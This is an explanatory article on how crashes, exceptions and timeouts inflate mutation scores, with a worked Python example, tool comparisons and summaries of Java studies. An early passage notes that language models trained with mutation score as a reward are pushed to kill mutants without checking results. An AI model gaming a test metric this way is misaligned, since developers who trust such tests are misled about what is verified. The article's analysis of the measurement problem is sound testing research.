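# Mutants killed by crashes, exceptions and timeouts, and how they inflate mutation scores

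## How a test can kill a mutant without checking any result

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and then passes or fails, and all the tests together make up the test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. It runs the tests on every mutant and counts how many mutants make at least one test fail. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The method rests on two assumptions from 1978: that competent programmers write programs only a few small mistakes away from correct ones, and that tests sensitive enough to catch small mistakes will also catch more complex faults.

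Coverage, an older measure, is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, whether or not the tests check the results. *Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) describes a test in Jaxen, a Java library for querying XML documents, that executed 83% of the statements in a parser but never checked what the parser returned. The test would have passed even if the parser had returned the wrong result.

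A test kills a mutant, a copy of the program with a planted fault, by failing when run on it. The test can fail because it finds a wrong result, but also because the program crashes or never finishes. A suite that checks no results can therefore still kill mutants, and each kill raises its mutation score.

This matters more now that language models write a lot of tests. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that researchers commonly judge those tests by coverage and mutation score. Some developers also use mutation score as a reward when they train the models. Training then favours whatever raises the score, including killing mutants without checking any result.

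### One function, eight mutants, two tests

The Python function below averages the numbers in a list. Its second argument, `skip`, is the number of items to leave out at the start and defaults to zero.

```python
def average(xs, skip=0):
    total = 0
    i = skip
    while i < len(xs):
        total += xs[i]
        i += 1
    return total / (len(xs) - skip)
```

For the list [2, 4, 6] the loop adds up 12, the last line divides by 3, and the function returns 4.

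One test, the call-only test, runs `average([2, 4, 6])` and ignores the returned value. The other, the asserting test, makes the same call, stores the value as `result`, and adds the line `assert result == 4`. This line is an assertion, which does nothing if the comparison holds and raises an error if it does not. Both tests pass on the original function. The table shows what happens when they run on eight mutants.

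| Change to the function | What happens on [2, 4, 6] | Call-only test | Asserting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i < len(xs)` becomes `i <= len(xs)` | Reads a fourth item that does not exist: IndexError | Killed | Killed, before the assertion runs |
| `i += 1` becomes `i = 1` | Adds the second item for ever | Killed by a time limit | Killed by a time limit |
| `total = 0` becomes `total = None` | Adds a number to nothing: TypeError | Killed | Killed, before the assertion runs |
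| `total = 0` becomes `total = 1` | Returns 4.33 | Survives | Killed by the assertion |
| `total += xs[i]` becomes `total -= xs[i]` | Returns −4 | Survives | Killed by the assertion |
| Division becomes multiplication | Returns 36 | Survives | Killed by the assertion |
| The return value becomes `None` | Returns `None` | Survives | Killed by the assertion |
| `len(xs) - skip` becomes `len(xs) + skip` | Returns 4, as before | Survives | Survives |

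A suite kills a mutant when at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives. The raw mutation score is the number of mutants killed for any reason, divided by the total number counted. The call-only test kills three of the eight mutants, for a score of 37.5%, while the asserting test kills seven, for a score of 87.5%.

One mutant survives both tests because neither sets `skip`, and adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it. A call with `skip=1` would expose the changed sign, since the original returns 5 and the mutant 2.5. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which behaves like the original on every input. Jia and Harman leave equivalent mutants out of the denominator, although no procedure can find them all. Veloso and Hora (2022), in *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods*, divide by every mutant the tool generated.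 The choice makes no difference in this example, because none of the eight mutants is equivalent.

### What decides that a run was wrong

The call-only test contains no assertions, yet it fails on three mutants, so something other than the test must have determined that those runs failed. That something is the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour.

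An oracle can be an explicit check, which is an assertion or similar statement that somebody wrote to compare the program's behaviour with an expectation. For example, whoever wrote `assert result == 4` had to know that the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. An oracle can also be an implicit check, which is a failure raised without any such statement. Python raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list, and Java raises one when a program follows a null reference, whatever the program is for. A time limit on the whole run is also an implicit check.

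Implicit checks are useful in their own right. Barr and colleagues stress that they need no specification or knowledge of the program's subject, and that they work on nearly all programs. Fuzzing, which feeds random inputs to a program and waits for it to crash, relies on them. But an implicit check can also flag behavior the programmer intended. For example, `average([])` stops with a division-by-zero error, and a programmer may well want it to.

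The two kinds of check are easy to confuse because Python and Java report both failed assertions and crashes as exceptions, which test software can distinguish only by type. JUnit, the standard test framework for Java, records an `AssertionError` as a "failure" and any other exception as an "error". Schuler and Zeller used the same distinction to separate explicit from implicit checks. But it usually makes no difference to the mutation score. Veloso and Hora list failure, error and time-out as three ways for a mutant to die, and all three add equally to the score.

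A kill is an assertion kill if the test failed because an explicit check failed, and an incidental kill if it failed because of a crash, an unexpected exception or a timeout. Shi and colleagues use "incidental" for crashes and exceptions. Timeouts belong with them because a test stuck in an endless loop has no result to compare.

### Four conditions for a fault to show

Most faults do nothing visible most of the time. Four things have to happen before one makes a test fail:

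1. The run reaches the faulty code.
2. The fault corrupts the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory or the point it has got to. The usual word is "infect".
3. The corruption spreads, or propagates, to somewhere the test can see.
4. Something reveals it.

Morell and Offutt described the first three conditions in their doctoral work in the 1980s. Li and Offutt (2017) added the fourth in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, because a test may not check the corrupted values that reach it.

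In the example, every test run reaches every mutant. The changed `skip` sign doesn't alter any value, so that mutant gets no further. The mutant that starts `total` at 1 corrupts the state immediately, and the error spreads to the returned 4.33. The call-only test discards that value and passes. Only the asserting test takes the last step of checking it.

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates the same gap with a subscription account. A customer has 10 in a wallet, pays a monthly fee of 10 and becomes an active member. The mutant changes "less than zero" to "less than or equal to zero" in a later line, so the program cancels the membership the customer has just paid for. The test still passes because it asserts only that the payment went through and that the wallet is empty, which are both true.

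They then traced 43,577 mutants through the test suites of ten Java projects, comparing the program's state in the original and mutated runs. Corruption that was still present when the changed method ended went on to reach the test 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the project. It was less certain to make the test fail once it got there. In nine projects, between 60% and 95% of the runs in which corruption reached the test ended in a failure, but in the tenth, a library for reading command lines, most such runs passed. Averaged over the projects, about 41% of the surviving mutants had produced a difference that the test code could have checked but didn't.

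A crash can make a test fail even if the test doesn't check the result. When the loop condition becomes "less than or equal", the loop runs once too often and tries to read `xs[3]` from a list whose last item is `xs[2]`, so Python raises an IndexError. Neither `average` nor the test catches the exception, so the test stops and counts as failed. All four conditions hold, and the run-time system satisfies the fourth.

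The same thing happens in the asserting test. The exception occurs while `average` is still running, so `assert result == 4` never executes. Du and colleagues often saw exceptions end runs in real test suites before the assertions executed. A test kills these mutants whether or not it contains assertions.

Li and Offutt compared oracles that check different amounts of a program's state and found that checking for exceptions alone was not effective at revealing failures. In the example, too, four of the eight mutants return a wrong answer without crashing, and the call-only test passes on all four.

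### Counting only what the assertions caught

An obvious correction is to use an assertion-only score, which is the number of assertion kills divided by all mutants counted. The call-only test drops from 37.5% to zero, which matches the fact that it checks no results. The asserting test drops from 87.5% to 50%, because the assertion caught four mutants and the run-time system and the time limit caught the other three.

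The correction is most useful for weak assertions. Suppose the test asserts only that the result is not `None`, so it would still accept 36 as the average of 2, 4 and 6. That assertion kills one extra mutant, the one that returns `None`, and brings the raw score to 50%, but the assertion-only score is 12.5%.

But better tests can't always raise the assertion-only score. A second test asserting that `average([2, 4, 6], skip=1)` equals 5 kills the last surviving mutant and brings the raw score to 100%. The assertion-only score is then five out of eight, or 62.5%, and no further assertion about the returned value will raise it, because for any `skip` of zero or more, each of the other three mutants either behaves exactly like the original or fails to return. A programmer could turn the two crashes into assertion kills by wrapping the call in code that catches every exception and fails an assertion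 instead, but this wouldn't check the average any better.

The highest possible assertion-only score for this function is therefore 62.5%. A function with fewer crash-prone mutants would have a higher maximum, so comparing assertion-only scores across programs without knowing their maximums could be as misleading as the raw score.

Schuler and Zeller consider the objection that it does not matter how a test suite finds a fault. They answer that implicit checks are outside the programmer's control and catch only the most glaring faults, so incidental kills reflect the quality of the test's inputs. That seems right, but they also treat mutants that fail only on implicit checks as a sign of poor oracles. The example gives some reason for caution about that inference, because three of the asserting test's seven kills are incidental and there is nothing wrong with its assertion. The share of incidental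 kills depends on which mutants the tool happened to make as well as on the tests.

### Two questions that look like one

People who worry about incidental kills tend to ask either what share of a suite's kills are incidental or how many kills would remain without the assertions. The two answers can differ, though for the asserting test both are three out of seven.

Adding one line to the test makes the two measures differ. Suppose the test calls `round(result)` after `assert result == 4`. On the mutant that returns `None`, the assertion fails first, so the kill is attributed to it and the incidental share stays at three out of seven, or 43%. If we delete only the assertion, `None` reaches `round`, Python raises a TypeError, and the mutant is still killed. Four of the seven kills, or 57%, therefore remain without the assertion.

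Deleting an assertion can also overstate how many kills depend on it. If the programmer had written the whole test on one line, as `assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4`, deleting that line would delete the call along with the check, and no kills would remain. The cleaner experiment therefore uses a stripped suite, which has its assertions removed but keeps its calls to the program.

Schuler and Zeller found that implicit checks accounted for 45% of the kills in seven Java projects, but 54% of the kills remained after they deleted every line containing an assertion.

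## What mutation tools count as a kill

Calculating either of those figures requires knowing why each mutant died. Mutation tools differ in how much of that information they keep and in which deaths they count as kills.

### Outcomes in PIT, Major and Stryker

PIT, a mutation testing tool for Java, lists seven outcomes for a mutant in its *Basic Concepts*: killed, lived, no coverage, non viable, timed out, memory error and run error. "No coverage" means that the mutant survived and no test ran the changed line, and "non viable" means that Java can't load the mutant. Timeouts have their own label, but everything else that makes a test fail counts as "killed", so a wrong result and an out-of-bounds read get the same label.

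Major, another Java tool, separates kills by cause. The module *Mutation.pm* runs Major on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. It labels each mutant the tests reach as FAIL for a failed assertion, EXC for an exception, TIME for a timeout or LIVE for a survivor.

Amalfitano, Paiva and colleagues (2022) compared eight Java tools in *How do Java mutation tools differ?* and reported that PIT and Major distinguish crashes, assertion kills and timeouts. The other six tools report only totals, such as the number of mutants killed. PIT's own list of outcomes supports the paper's claim only for timeouts, so anyone who wants an assertion-only score from PIT has to find out some other way why each killing test failed.

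Stryker is a family of mutation tools for JavaScript, C# and Scala. Stryker's *Mutant states and metrics* defines its score as follows:

> mutation score = (killed + timeout) / (killed + timeout + survived + no coverage) × 100

Stryker counts a timeout as detected because, if a programmer made the same change by mistake, the build server that runs the tests on new code would never finish, and somebody would notice. This is a good reason to think the fault would be found, but it doesn't show that the tests check any results. The same argument would apply to crashes, which Stryker also counts.

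The formula leaves out two other outcomes, compile errors and runtime errors. A runtime error here means that the test run itself broke down, perhaps because the test runner ran out of memory or the mutated code was no longer valid JavaScript. If the program instead throws an exception inside a test, the test fails and the mutant counts as killed.

Stryker's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the mutant may or may not have caused such an error, so Stryker doesn't count it as a kill. In its example, a line loads a module by joining two strings, `require('f' + 's')`. Changing the plus to a minus makes the module name invalid, and the JavaScript runtime throws an `AssertionError` while loading the file, before any test has asserted anything. Anyone who sorts kills by exception type alone would count this as an assertion kill.

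| What happens | PIT | Major | Stryker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion fails | Killed | FAIL | Killed |
| The program throws an exception that the test doesn't catch | Killed | EXC | Killed |
| The run exceeds the time limit | Timed out, counts as killed | TIME | Timeout, counts as detected |
| The test process runs out of memory | Memory error | No separate label | Runtime error, left out of the score |
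| The test runner fails | Run error | No separate label | Runtime error, left out of the score |

Python tools make similar distinctions. According to irradiate's *understanding results*, the tool counts timeouts as kills because the mutation broke the program. Protea's *Mutation Testing* describes how one Python project uses Cosmic Ray, which labels mutants "incompetent" if they crash on import or aren't valid Python. The score excludes these mutants.

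Whether a crash counts as a kill can therefore depend on where it happens. Suppose a mutant subtracts one string from another, which Python doesn't allow. If the line is at the top level of a file, Python runs it on import and the mutant is incompetent. If the line is inside a function, it doesn't run until a test calls the function, and the mutant then counts as killed.

### The same suite under different rules

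The Rust tool dev-mutate excludes timeouts from both the numerator and the denominator of the mutation score because they don't reflect the quality of the tests. Neither Stryker nor dev-mutate works on Python, but their formulas would give different scores for the `average` example, in which one of the eight mutants loops forever.

| | Stryker's rule | dev-mutate's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call-only test | 3 of 8, or 37.5% | 2 of 7, or 28.6% |
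| Asserting test | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | 6 of 7, or 85.7% |

Removing a kill lowers the weaker test's score more. If a test kills *k* of *n* mutants, removing one kill from the numerator and denominator lowers the score by (*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), which grows with the number of survivors. The call-only test has five survivors, and its score falls by 8.9 percentage points, while the asserting test has one, and its score falls by 1.8.

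The argument for excluding timeouts applies just as well to crashes. The call-only test checks nothing, and its two remaining kills are an IndexError and a TypeError, but dev-mutate's formula still counts them. When Veloso and Hora scored individual test methods with a modified version of PIT, they also excluded timeouts, to reduce noise in the results, but kept exceptions as kills.

Even under a single rule, two endless loops can count differently. If `average` also copied each number into a list, the looping mutant might fill the computer's memory before reaching the time limit. If that crashed the test runner, Stryker would record a runtime error instead of a timeout, and the call-only test's score would drop from 37.5% to 28.6%.

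PIT gives memory errors their own label, but *Basic Concepts* doesn't specify whether they count towards the score. They are also ambiguous evidence, since the mutant may have used more memory than the original, or memory may have run out from PIT running the tests so many times. PIT's advice for frequent memory errors is to give the tests more memory.

Mutation scores also differ in whether they count mutants in code that no test reaches. Suppose the file with `average` also contains a second function, with four mutants and no tests. Stryker's main score for the call-only test falls from 37.5% (3 of 8) to 25% (3 of 12), but its score for covered code stays at 37.5%. PIT's *Maven Quick Start* similarly defines the mutation score as the share of all mutants killed, and "test strength" as the share killed among those that the tests reached. Two published scores are hard to compare unless both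 come with their denominators.

### Where the reason for a kill gets lost

A test framework catches the exception that makes a test fail, so it can identify the cause. Frameworks differ in how much they report. Python's built-in framework, unittest, separates failures from errors, as JUnit does.

pytest, a popular alternative, reports both as "failed". It does use the word "error", but for exceptions outside the test itself, for example in code that prepares the test's data. A count of pytest's errors is therefore not a count of crashes in the program under test. The type of exception still appears in pytest's detailed output, so a mutation tool could recover it from there.

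Some tools run the tests as a separate command and read only its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. pytest returns 0 if every test passed and 1 if any test failed, so a failed `assert result == 4` and an IndexError produce the same number. The Python tool mutatest is set up this way and runs `pytest` by default, as its *Command Line Controls* shows. Stryker's JavaScript version can also run any command the user gives it, and Stryker's *Configuration* notes that the tool can't get any more information about the tests in this mode.

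A tool can compute a raw mutation score from exit codes alone. An assertion-only score also requires the reason each mutant was killed, which nobody can reconstruct from the raw score afterwards.

### Stopping at the first failing test

One failing test is enough to kill a mutant, so many tools stop at the first failure to save time. According to PIT's *Mutation testing systems for Java compared*, PIT splits test classes into individual tests and runs them until one kills the mutant. Any reason recorded for the kill then comes from the first test to fail.

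In the `average` example, the asserting test's assertion kills the mutant that returns `None`. A second test that runs `round(average([2, 4, 6]))` and asserts nothing would kill the same mutant with a TypeError. The kill counts as an assertion kill if the asserting test runs first and as an incidental kill otherwise, but the raw score is the same either way.

PIT discards tests that don't run the changed line and sorts the rest from fastest to slowest, giving priority to tests whose class name matches the class under test, such as `FooTest` for `Foo`. The order doesn't depend on what the tests check.

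Within a single test, too, the recorded reason is whatever went wrong first.

Some tools can keep running tests after one kills a mutant and produce a kill matrix, a table of which tests kill which mutants. Amalfitano and colleagues found that Major, MuJava and Bacterio could do this for individual test methods, and Jumble only for whole test classes. They listed no kill matrix for PIT, but its `fullMutationMatrix` option continues after a failure and records the other failing tests. According to PIT's release notes, the option was added in version 1.4.3, before the version they examined. It is off by default, and PIT's developers describe it as only partially supported and added because researchers asked for it.

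Stryker's equivalent option is `disableBail`. Turning it on for one of Stryker's own packages raised the running time from 2 minutes 33 seconds to 2 minutes 45 seconds. Stryker's C# version has a similar setting.

A full list of failing tests still doesn't show why each one failed. Edgpaez (2021), in *feat(test runner): Support for disable bail*, added the option to the JavaScript version but kept only the first failing test's error message, so a user could learn that ten tests kill a mutant but see why only one of them failed.

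Amalfitano and colleagues note that people who use mutants to improve their tests rarely compute a full matrix, because it takes so much computing time. But *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2023) used matrices from Major to locate real faults. When tests fail on a new version of a program, its technique looks for code whose mutants had earlier made the same tests fail. It ranked the faulty method first for 113 of 224 faults. Stopping at the first failing test for each mutant would have lost most of the pattern of failures that the technique relies on.

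### Time limits

No tool can work out for every program whether it will ever finish, so mutation tools guess from how long the program runs. PIT sets a time limit for each test by multiplying the test's running time on the original program by 1.25 and adding four seconds. A test that normally takes 10 milliseconds gets just over four seconds, and one that takes 20 seconds gets 29. Users can change both the multiplier and the added time.

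Stryker's JavaScript version also sets its timeout by combining a multiple of the normal running time with a fixed allowance. In version 3.2.4 the multiple was 1.5 by default, and users were advised to raise it if mutants tended to slow the code without making it loop forever. Without that adjustment, a mutant that returns the right answer slowly can count as detected.

Tests can also time out on mutants that aren't slow. Java loads a class the first time a program needs it, which can take several seconds in code that uses certain XML libraries, according to PIT's documentation. That time is added to the first test that runs. PIT runs the tests in a different order on the mutants, so a test that previously took milliseconds may have to load the classes and exceed its limit. Other programs running on the same machine can also slow a test enough to exceed its limit.

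As a result, PIT may record the same mutant as timed out on one run and as killed or surviving on the next. The score changes only if the mutant would otherwise have survived; if it would have been killed anyway, only the recorded reason changes. In the `average` example, the mutant with the changed `skip` sign behaves exactly like the original on [2, 4, 6], but a long enough pause on a busy machine would make PIT count it as killed, raising the call-only test's score from 37.5% to 50%.

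PIT's remedy is a longer fixed allowance, but PIT then spends more time on mutants that really do loop forever. With 100 such mutants tested one at a time, a four-second allowance adds nearly seven minutes to the run, and a 30-second allowance adds 50 minutes.

Another approach is to avoid creating such mutants. Amalfitano and colleagues list PIT, Major and Judy as tools that try to predict which changes will cause endless loops and leave them out. The same test suite can have fewer timeout kills under one tool than under another because the tools create different mutants.

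## How often mutants die by crash in real test suites

Few mutation tools record why each mutant died, so researchers have had to modify the tools to find out. They run the developers' existing tests, unchanged, on each mutant and record how each test fails.

### Failing tests and killed mutants

In *To Kill a Mutant*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2023) studied ten Java projects this way, including Gson, which converts Java objects to JSON and back, and Joda-Time, a date and time library. Crashes caused a substantial share of the test failures that killed mutants, and certain types of exception were common causes. The same mutation could also make different tests fail for different reasons. Du, Palepu and Jones suggest that practitioners consider this when interpreting a mutation score.

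Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) measured the effect in eleven Java libraries in *Covered Is Not Checked*. Each of their mutants forces one condition, such as `i < n`, to be always true or always false. They ran each mutant against every test that reached the condition, rather than stopping at the first failure, and recorded whether each failing test failed through an assertion or an unexpected exception.

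PIT would report 26,386 of these mutants as killed. Exceptions alone killed 6,944 of them (26.3%), with no assertion failing in any test. Another 494 mutants died only because they timed out or ran out of memory. If those are also counted as kills, 27.7% of all kills were incidental.

Crashes look twice as common when counted by failing test runs, where one run is one test on one mutant. Of the runs that detected a mutant, 52.6% ended in an exception.

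| Project | Detecting runs that ended in an exception | Killed mutants that only exceptions caught |
|---|---|---|
| commons-validator | 24.8% | 15.3% |
| commons-csv | 33.4% | 16.6% |
| threeten-extra | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| jfreechart | 31.7% | 20.7% |
| jsoup | 60.1% | 21.2% |
| commons-codec | 47.2% | 22.4% |
| jfreesvg | 30.7% | 23.2% |
| commons-cli | 58.4% | 30.6% |
| jackson-core | 65.7% | 32.7% |
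| commons-jxpath | 76.0% | 44.4% |
| joda-convert | 72.5% | 45.7% |
| All eleven | 52.6% | 26.3% |

The columns differ because several tests can fail on the same mutant. If nine tests crash on a mutant and a tenth fails an assertion, the mutant adds nine crashes to the first column and nothing to the second. In jsoup, an HTML parser, 60% of the test runs that detected a mutant did so by crashing, but most of those mutants also made an assertion fail somewhere in the suite.

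The second column matters more for the mutation score, which counts mutants rather than failing tests. A tool that stops at the first failing test would report a figure in between. It would attribute 26.3% of these kills to crashes, plus any where a crashing test ran before one that failed an assertion.

Schuler and Zeller's figure of 45% for implicit checks is near the top of the range in the second column, but the studies used different mutants, which alone could account for much of the gap. Forcing a condition can disable a safeguard. For example, if a method checks that a value isn't null before using it, one of the mutants skips the check, and the program may then crash. Changing a plus to a minus rarely has that effect, so the 26.3% may not hold for a tool's full set of changes.

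### What throws the exceptions

Du and colleagues call exceptions from outside the program's own code exogenous crashes. These include any exception that the Java virtual machine or a third-party library throws. Other exceptions come from checks that programmers put into the program on purpose, for example to reject a negative number. Du and colleagues call these checks source-code oracles.

A source-code oracle can turn a silent error into a kill without any change to the tests. Suppose another function should call `average([2, 4, 6], skip=1)`, which returns 5. A mutant changes the call to pass −1 instead. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so the loop adds the last item twice and `average` returns 4.5. A test that doesn't check the result still passes. If `average` began by raising a ValueError for any negative `skip`, the same test would fail, and the mutant would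 count as killed.

In that case, someone wrote the expectation into the program instead of the test. The kill is good evidence that the program guards against bad input, but it is no better than any other crash as evidence about the test.

In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du and colleagues measured how often mutants change the way a method ends, typically from returning a value to throwing an exception. They checked this when the mutated method first finished. The first two columns of figures below cover all test runs that executed a mutant. The last two exclude mutants that only replace a return value, because those can't make the method itself throw.

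| Project | Runs with corrupted state when the method ended | Of those, corruption that reached the end of the test | Failing runs in which the method ended abnormally | Of those, exceptions from the program's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdk-data | 67% | 93% | 48% | 15% |
| commons-cli | 74% | 90% | 30% | 41% |
| commons-codec | 77% | 89% | 29% | 23% |
| commons-text | 71% | 92% | 28% | 38% |
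| commons-validator | 71% | 85% | 37% | 23% |
| dyn4j | 69% | 86% | 53% | 47% |
| jfreechart | 68% | 92% | 33% | 40% |
| jline-reader | 77% | 93% | 46% | 16% |
| joda-money | 64% | 86% | 29% | 57% |
| spotify-web-api | 94% | 90% | 25% | 0% |

In the ten projects combined, abnormal exits account for 40% of failing runs, and the programs' own checks threw about a third of those exceptions. The share of abnormal exits ranges from 25% to 53% by project and exceeds half only in dyn4j, a physics engine, although the paper's introduction describes an abnormal exit as the usual form that corruption takes.

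These percentages are only a rough guide to how many runs crashed. They exclude any exception thrown after the changed method has returned, as when a method returns null and its caller then tries to use it. They may also include some runs in which a method should have thrown an exception and didn't, which a test can check for explicitly.

The high figures in the second column, 85% to 93%, partly reflect crashes rather than wrong values travelling through the program. This is because Du and colleagues count any uncaught exception that fails the test as corruption that reached the test.

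Similar shares of abnormal exits can have different causes. In dyn4j the share is 53%, and nearly half of those exceptions came from checks in the program. In jline-reader, which reads and edits command lines, the share is 46%, but few of the exceptions were deliberate. Its tests let most corruption pass, and only 22% of all its runs failed. When assertions catch little, crashes make up more of the failures. A high crash share can therefore result from weak assertions or from a program that readily throws exceptions.

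How often crashes kill mutants also depends on the kind of change. Du and colleagues broke their results down by mutation operator, the rule a tool uses to make a change.

| Change | Runs with corrupted state when the method ended | Runs in which the test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a returned object with null | 94% | 75% |
| Reverse a condition, such as "equal" to "not equal" | 80% | 59% |
| Delete a call to a method that returns nothing | 59% | 14% |
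| Shift a boundary, such as "less than" to "less than or equal" | 29% | 26% |

The second column includes failures of every kind, so it doesn't rank the operators by how often they cause crashes. But the difference between returning null and deleting a call may partly reflect crashes. A Java program that tries to use a null reference throws an exception, whatever the test checks. A program that skips a call often keeps running in a state that looks normal, so only a specific assertion would detect the change. Du and colleagues advise researchers evaluating assertions to design operators that avoid immediate crashes.

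One type of exception can cause a test to be counted as killing a mutant when the test never runs the changed code. Java runs some code once, when it loads a class, and throws an `ExceptionInInitializerError` if that code fails. Every test that needs the class can then fail. Rahman and colleagues had PIT list every test that killed each mutant, which gave 661,871 pairs of mutant and test. In 34,920 of the pairs, or 5%, the test never reached the changed code, often because of this error. The mutation score hardly changes, since only 106 killed mutants had no valid killing test. These false kills matter more to anyone who uses the list to judge individual tests.

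### What a crash hides

A crash ends the test early, so we can't tell whether the remaining assertions would have caught the fault. The following test has two assertions about `average`.

```python
def test_average():
    assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4
    assert average([2, 4, 6], skip=1) == 5
```

Suppose a mutant changes `len(xs) - skip` to `len(xs) * skip`. In the first call `skip` is zero, so the function divides by zero and Python raises an exception. The kill is incidental, and the exception stops the test before the second assertion, which would have failed because the mutant returns 3.33 instead of 5. If the two assertions were swapped, an assertion would kill the mutant instead.

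The share of crash kills therefore overstates how much crashes inflate the score, because some of those kills come from tests whose assertions would have caught the same fault if the program had kept running. The kills that do inflate the score come from tests that check nothing relevant.

Rahman and colleagues' method detects some of the assertions hidden by crashes, but only those in other tests. If the two lines of `test_average` were separate tests, one would crash and the other would fail its assertion, so they would not count the mutant as caught only by exceptions. When an assertion comes after the crash in the same test, it never runs, and they can't tell whether it would have failed. Their 26.3% therefore probably overstates the share of killed mutants that the suite's assertions could not have caught.

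The same figure can underestimate what the tests would score without assertions, because a failed assertion can end a test before a later line crashes, as in the earlier test with `round(result)`. Measuring how often this happens requires changing the tests, which these studies did not do.

A failed assertion, like a crash, stops a test before the rest of its code runs. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) examines this kind of early termination. It cites an earlier survey of more than 30,000 assertions in 105 projects, in which 17.4% of test cases had three or more assertions. In such tests, recording only the first failure can miss several later ones.

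### How much individual assertions contribute

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, counted how many mutants each assertion killed. They used the same ten projects as in *Ripples of a Mutation*, with 46,958 mutants. Many tests killed a large number of mutants, but the number killed by each assertion within them varied widely, and many assertions killed none.

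The most striking case is `testIPv6` in commons-validator, a library that checks whether data such as internet addresses are well formed. The test has more than 500 lines and 472 assertions, but only 28 of the assertions killed any mutants.

The other 444 assertions may still be useful. JUnit normally ends a test at the first assertion that fails, so the 28 are probably the ones that failed first on some mutant. A later assertion in the same test isn't recorded as catching that mutant, even if it would have. The count may also depend on which mutants were generated, because a check on an unusual address can be valuable even if no mutant happened to break that case.

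Surviving mutants show more directly what assertions miss, because no crash or earlier failure cuts the test short. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du and colleagues found that between 18.5% and 89.4% of survivors, depending on the project, produced a difference that the test code could have checked. Including differences visible only inside the program raised the range to 35.6–91.6%.

The follow-up identified the exact values that differed and turned them into possible assertions. It found that new assertions in existing tests could kill 5,504 of the 13,484 surviving mutants, or 41%. The share ranged from 19% in commons-validator to 84% in spotify-web-api, a Java client for Spotify's online service. One of that project's tests checks that a track's analysis contains one audio segment. Also checking that the segment isn't null would kill a survivor.

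Each of the 5,504 mutants left differences in an average of 118 places, spread over 14 tests. Du and colleagues could kill them all with 1,684 new assertions in 900 tests, since one assertion often catches several mutants.

Du and colleagues doubt that developers would adopt some of the candidate assertions, such as one that checks the exact wording of an error message and another that checks whether a file handle deep inside one of Java's own classes is valid. They had not yet asked any developers.

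Rahman and colleagues provide a further reason for caution. Of their 12,822 surviving mutants, 53.2% never changed the path that any test took through the program, so no new assertion in those tests could have caught them. Another 46.6% did change the path, but every affected test still passed. The researchers examined a sample of 22 undetected changes of this second kind:

- Eleven gave the same result on the inputs that the tests used, so catching them would take a different input.
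- Eight altered the program's state but not the result that mattered, for example by skipping a shortcut that only saves time.
- Two produced a visible difference that no assertion checked.
- One was a side effect of the way the researchers took their measurements.

So only two of the 22 clearly called for a new assertion. This suggests that a difference in state is often not an error that a developer would want a test to catch. The sample is small and covers only forced conditions, so it doesn't refute the figure of 41%, but that figure is better read as an upper limit on what stronger assertions would usefully add to these tests.

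### Other projects and other languages

All of these figures come from open-source Java projects with human-written tests. For their two later studies, Du and colleagues chose projects that make little use of threads or mocks. A mock stands in for another part of a system, such as a mail server, and a test can check which calls the program made to it.

Excluding such projects omits one kind of explicit check. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) examined 240 tests that use mocks. In 138 of them (58%), checks on the mocks killed at least one mutant that the ordinary assertions missed. A study of only ordinary assertions would therefore understate what the tests check in code that relies heavily on mocks.

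The results may change more in another language, because languages differ in which mistakes they turn into exceptions. The mutant of `average` whose loop runs once too often raises an IndexError in Python, and the same code in Java would also throw an exception. In JavaScript, reading past the end of an array gives `undefined`, and adding that to a number gives `NaN` ("not a number"), so the function would return `NaN` and the call-only test would pass. In C, the program may read whatever comes next in memory and return a wrong number.

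Extra run-time checks can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) measured how many mutants fuzzers could kill, then repeated the experiment with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. The fuzzers killed more mutants the second time because AddressSanitizer gave them a better oracle, without anyone having to write assertions.

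Unlike in C, crashes probably account for a larger share of kills in Python than in the Java studies, though this depends on whether Python tools make many mutants that cause type errors. Java's compiler rejects many type errors before the program runs. If `total` were declared as an integer, a Java tool couldn't produce a working version of the mutant that sets `total` to `None`. Python accepts the change and raises a TypeError when the loop tries to add to `total`.

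## What remains of the score when assertions are removed

To find out how many mutants a suite would kill if it checked nothing, researchers delete its assertions and run the mutants again.

### Suites with every assertion deleted

In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) deleted every line of test code that called a JUnit assert method in seven open-source Java projects. They made sure that the remaining tests still passed on the original programs, then counted the mutants those tests killed.

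| Project | Kills by the intact suite | Of those, by implicit checks | Kills without assertions | Share of original kills | Of the remaining kills, by implicit checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons-Lang | 13,415 | 32% | 3,377 | 25% | 84% |
| Barbecue | 1,036 | 41% | 357 | 34% | 94% |
| JTopas | 1,295 | 43% | 597 | 46% | 100% |
| Joda-Time | 12,164 | 44% | 6,094 | 50% | 85% |
| XStream | 7,764 | 65% | 5,156 | 66% | 95% |
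| Jaxen | 4,154 | 62% | 3,298 | 79% | 88% |
| AspectJ | 5,736 | 37% | 5,529 | 96% | 47% |
| All seven | 45,564 | 45% | 24,408 | 54% | 79% |

Just over half of the kills remained overall after the assertions were removed, but the share varied widely between projects. Commons-Lang, a library of helper functions, lost three quarters of its kills, while AspectJ, an extension to the Java language, lost almost none. Null pointer exceptions caused most of the remaining kills.

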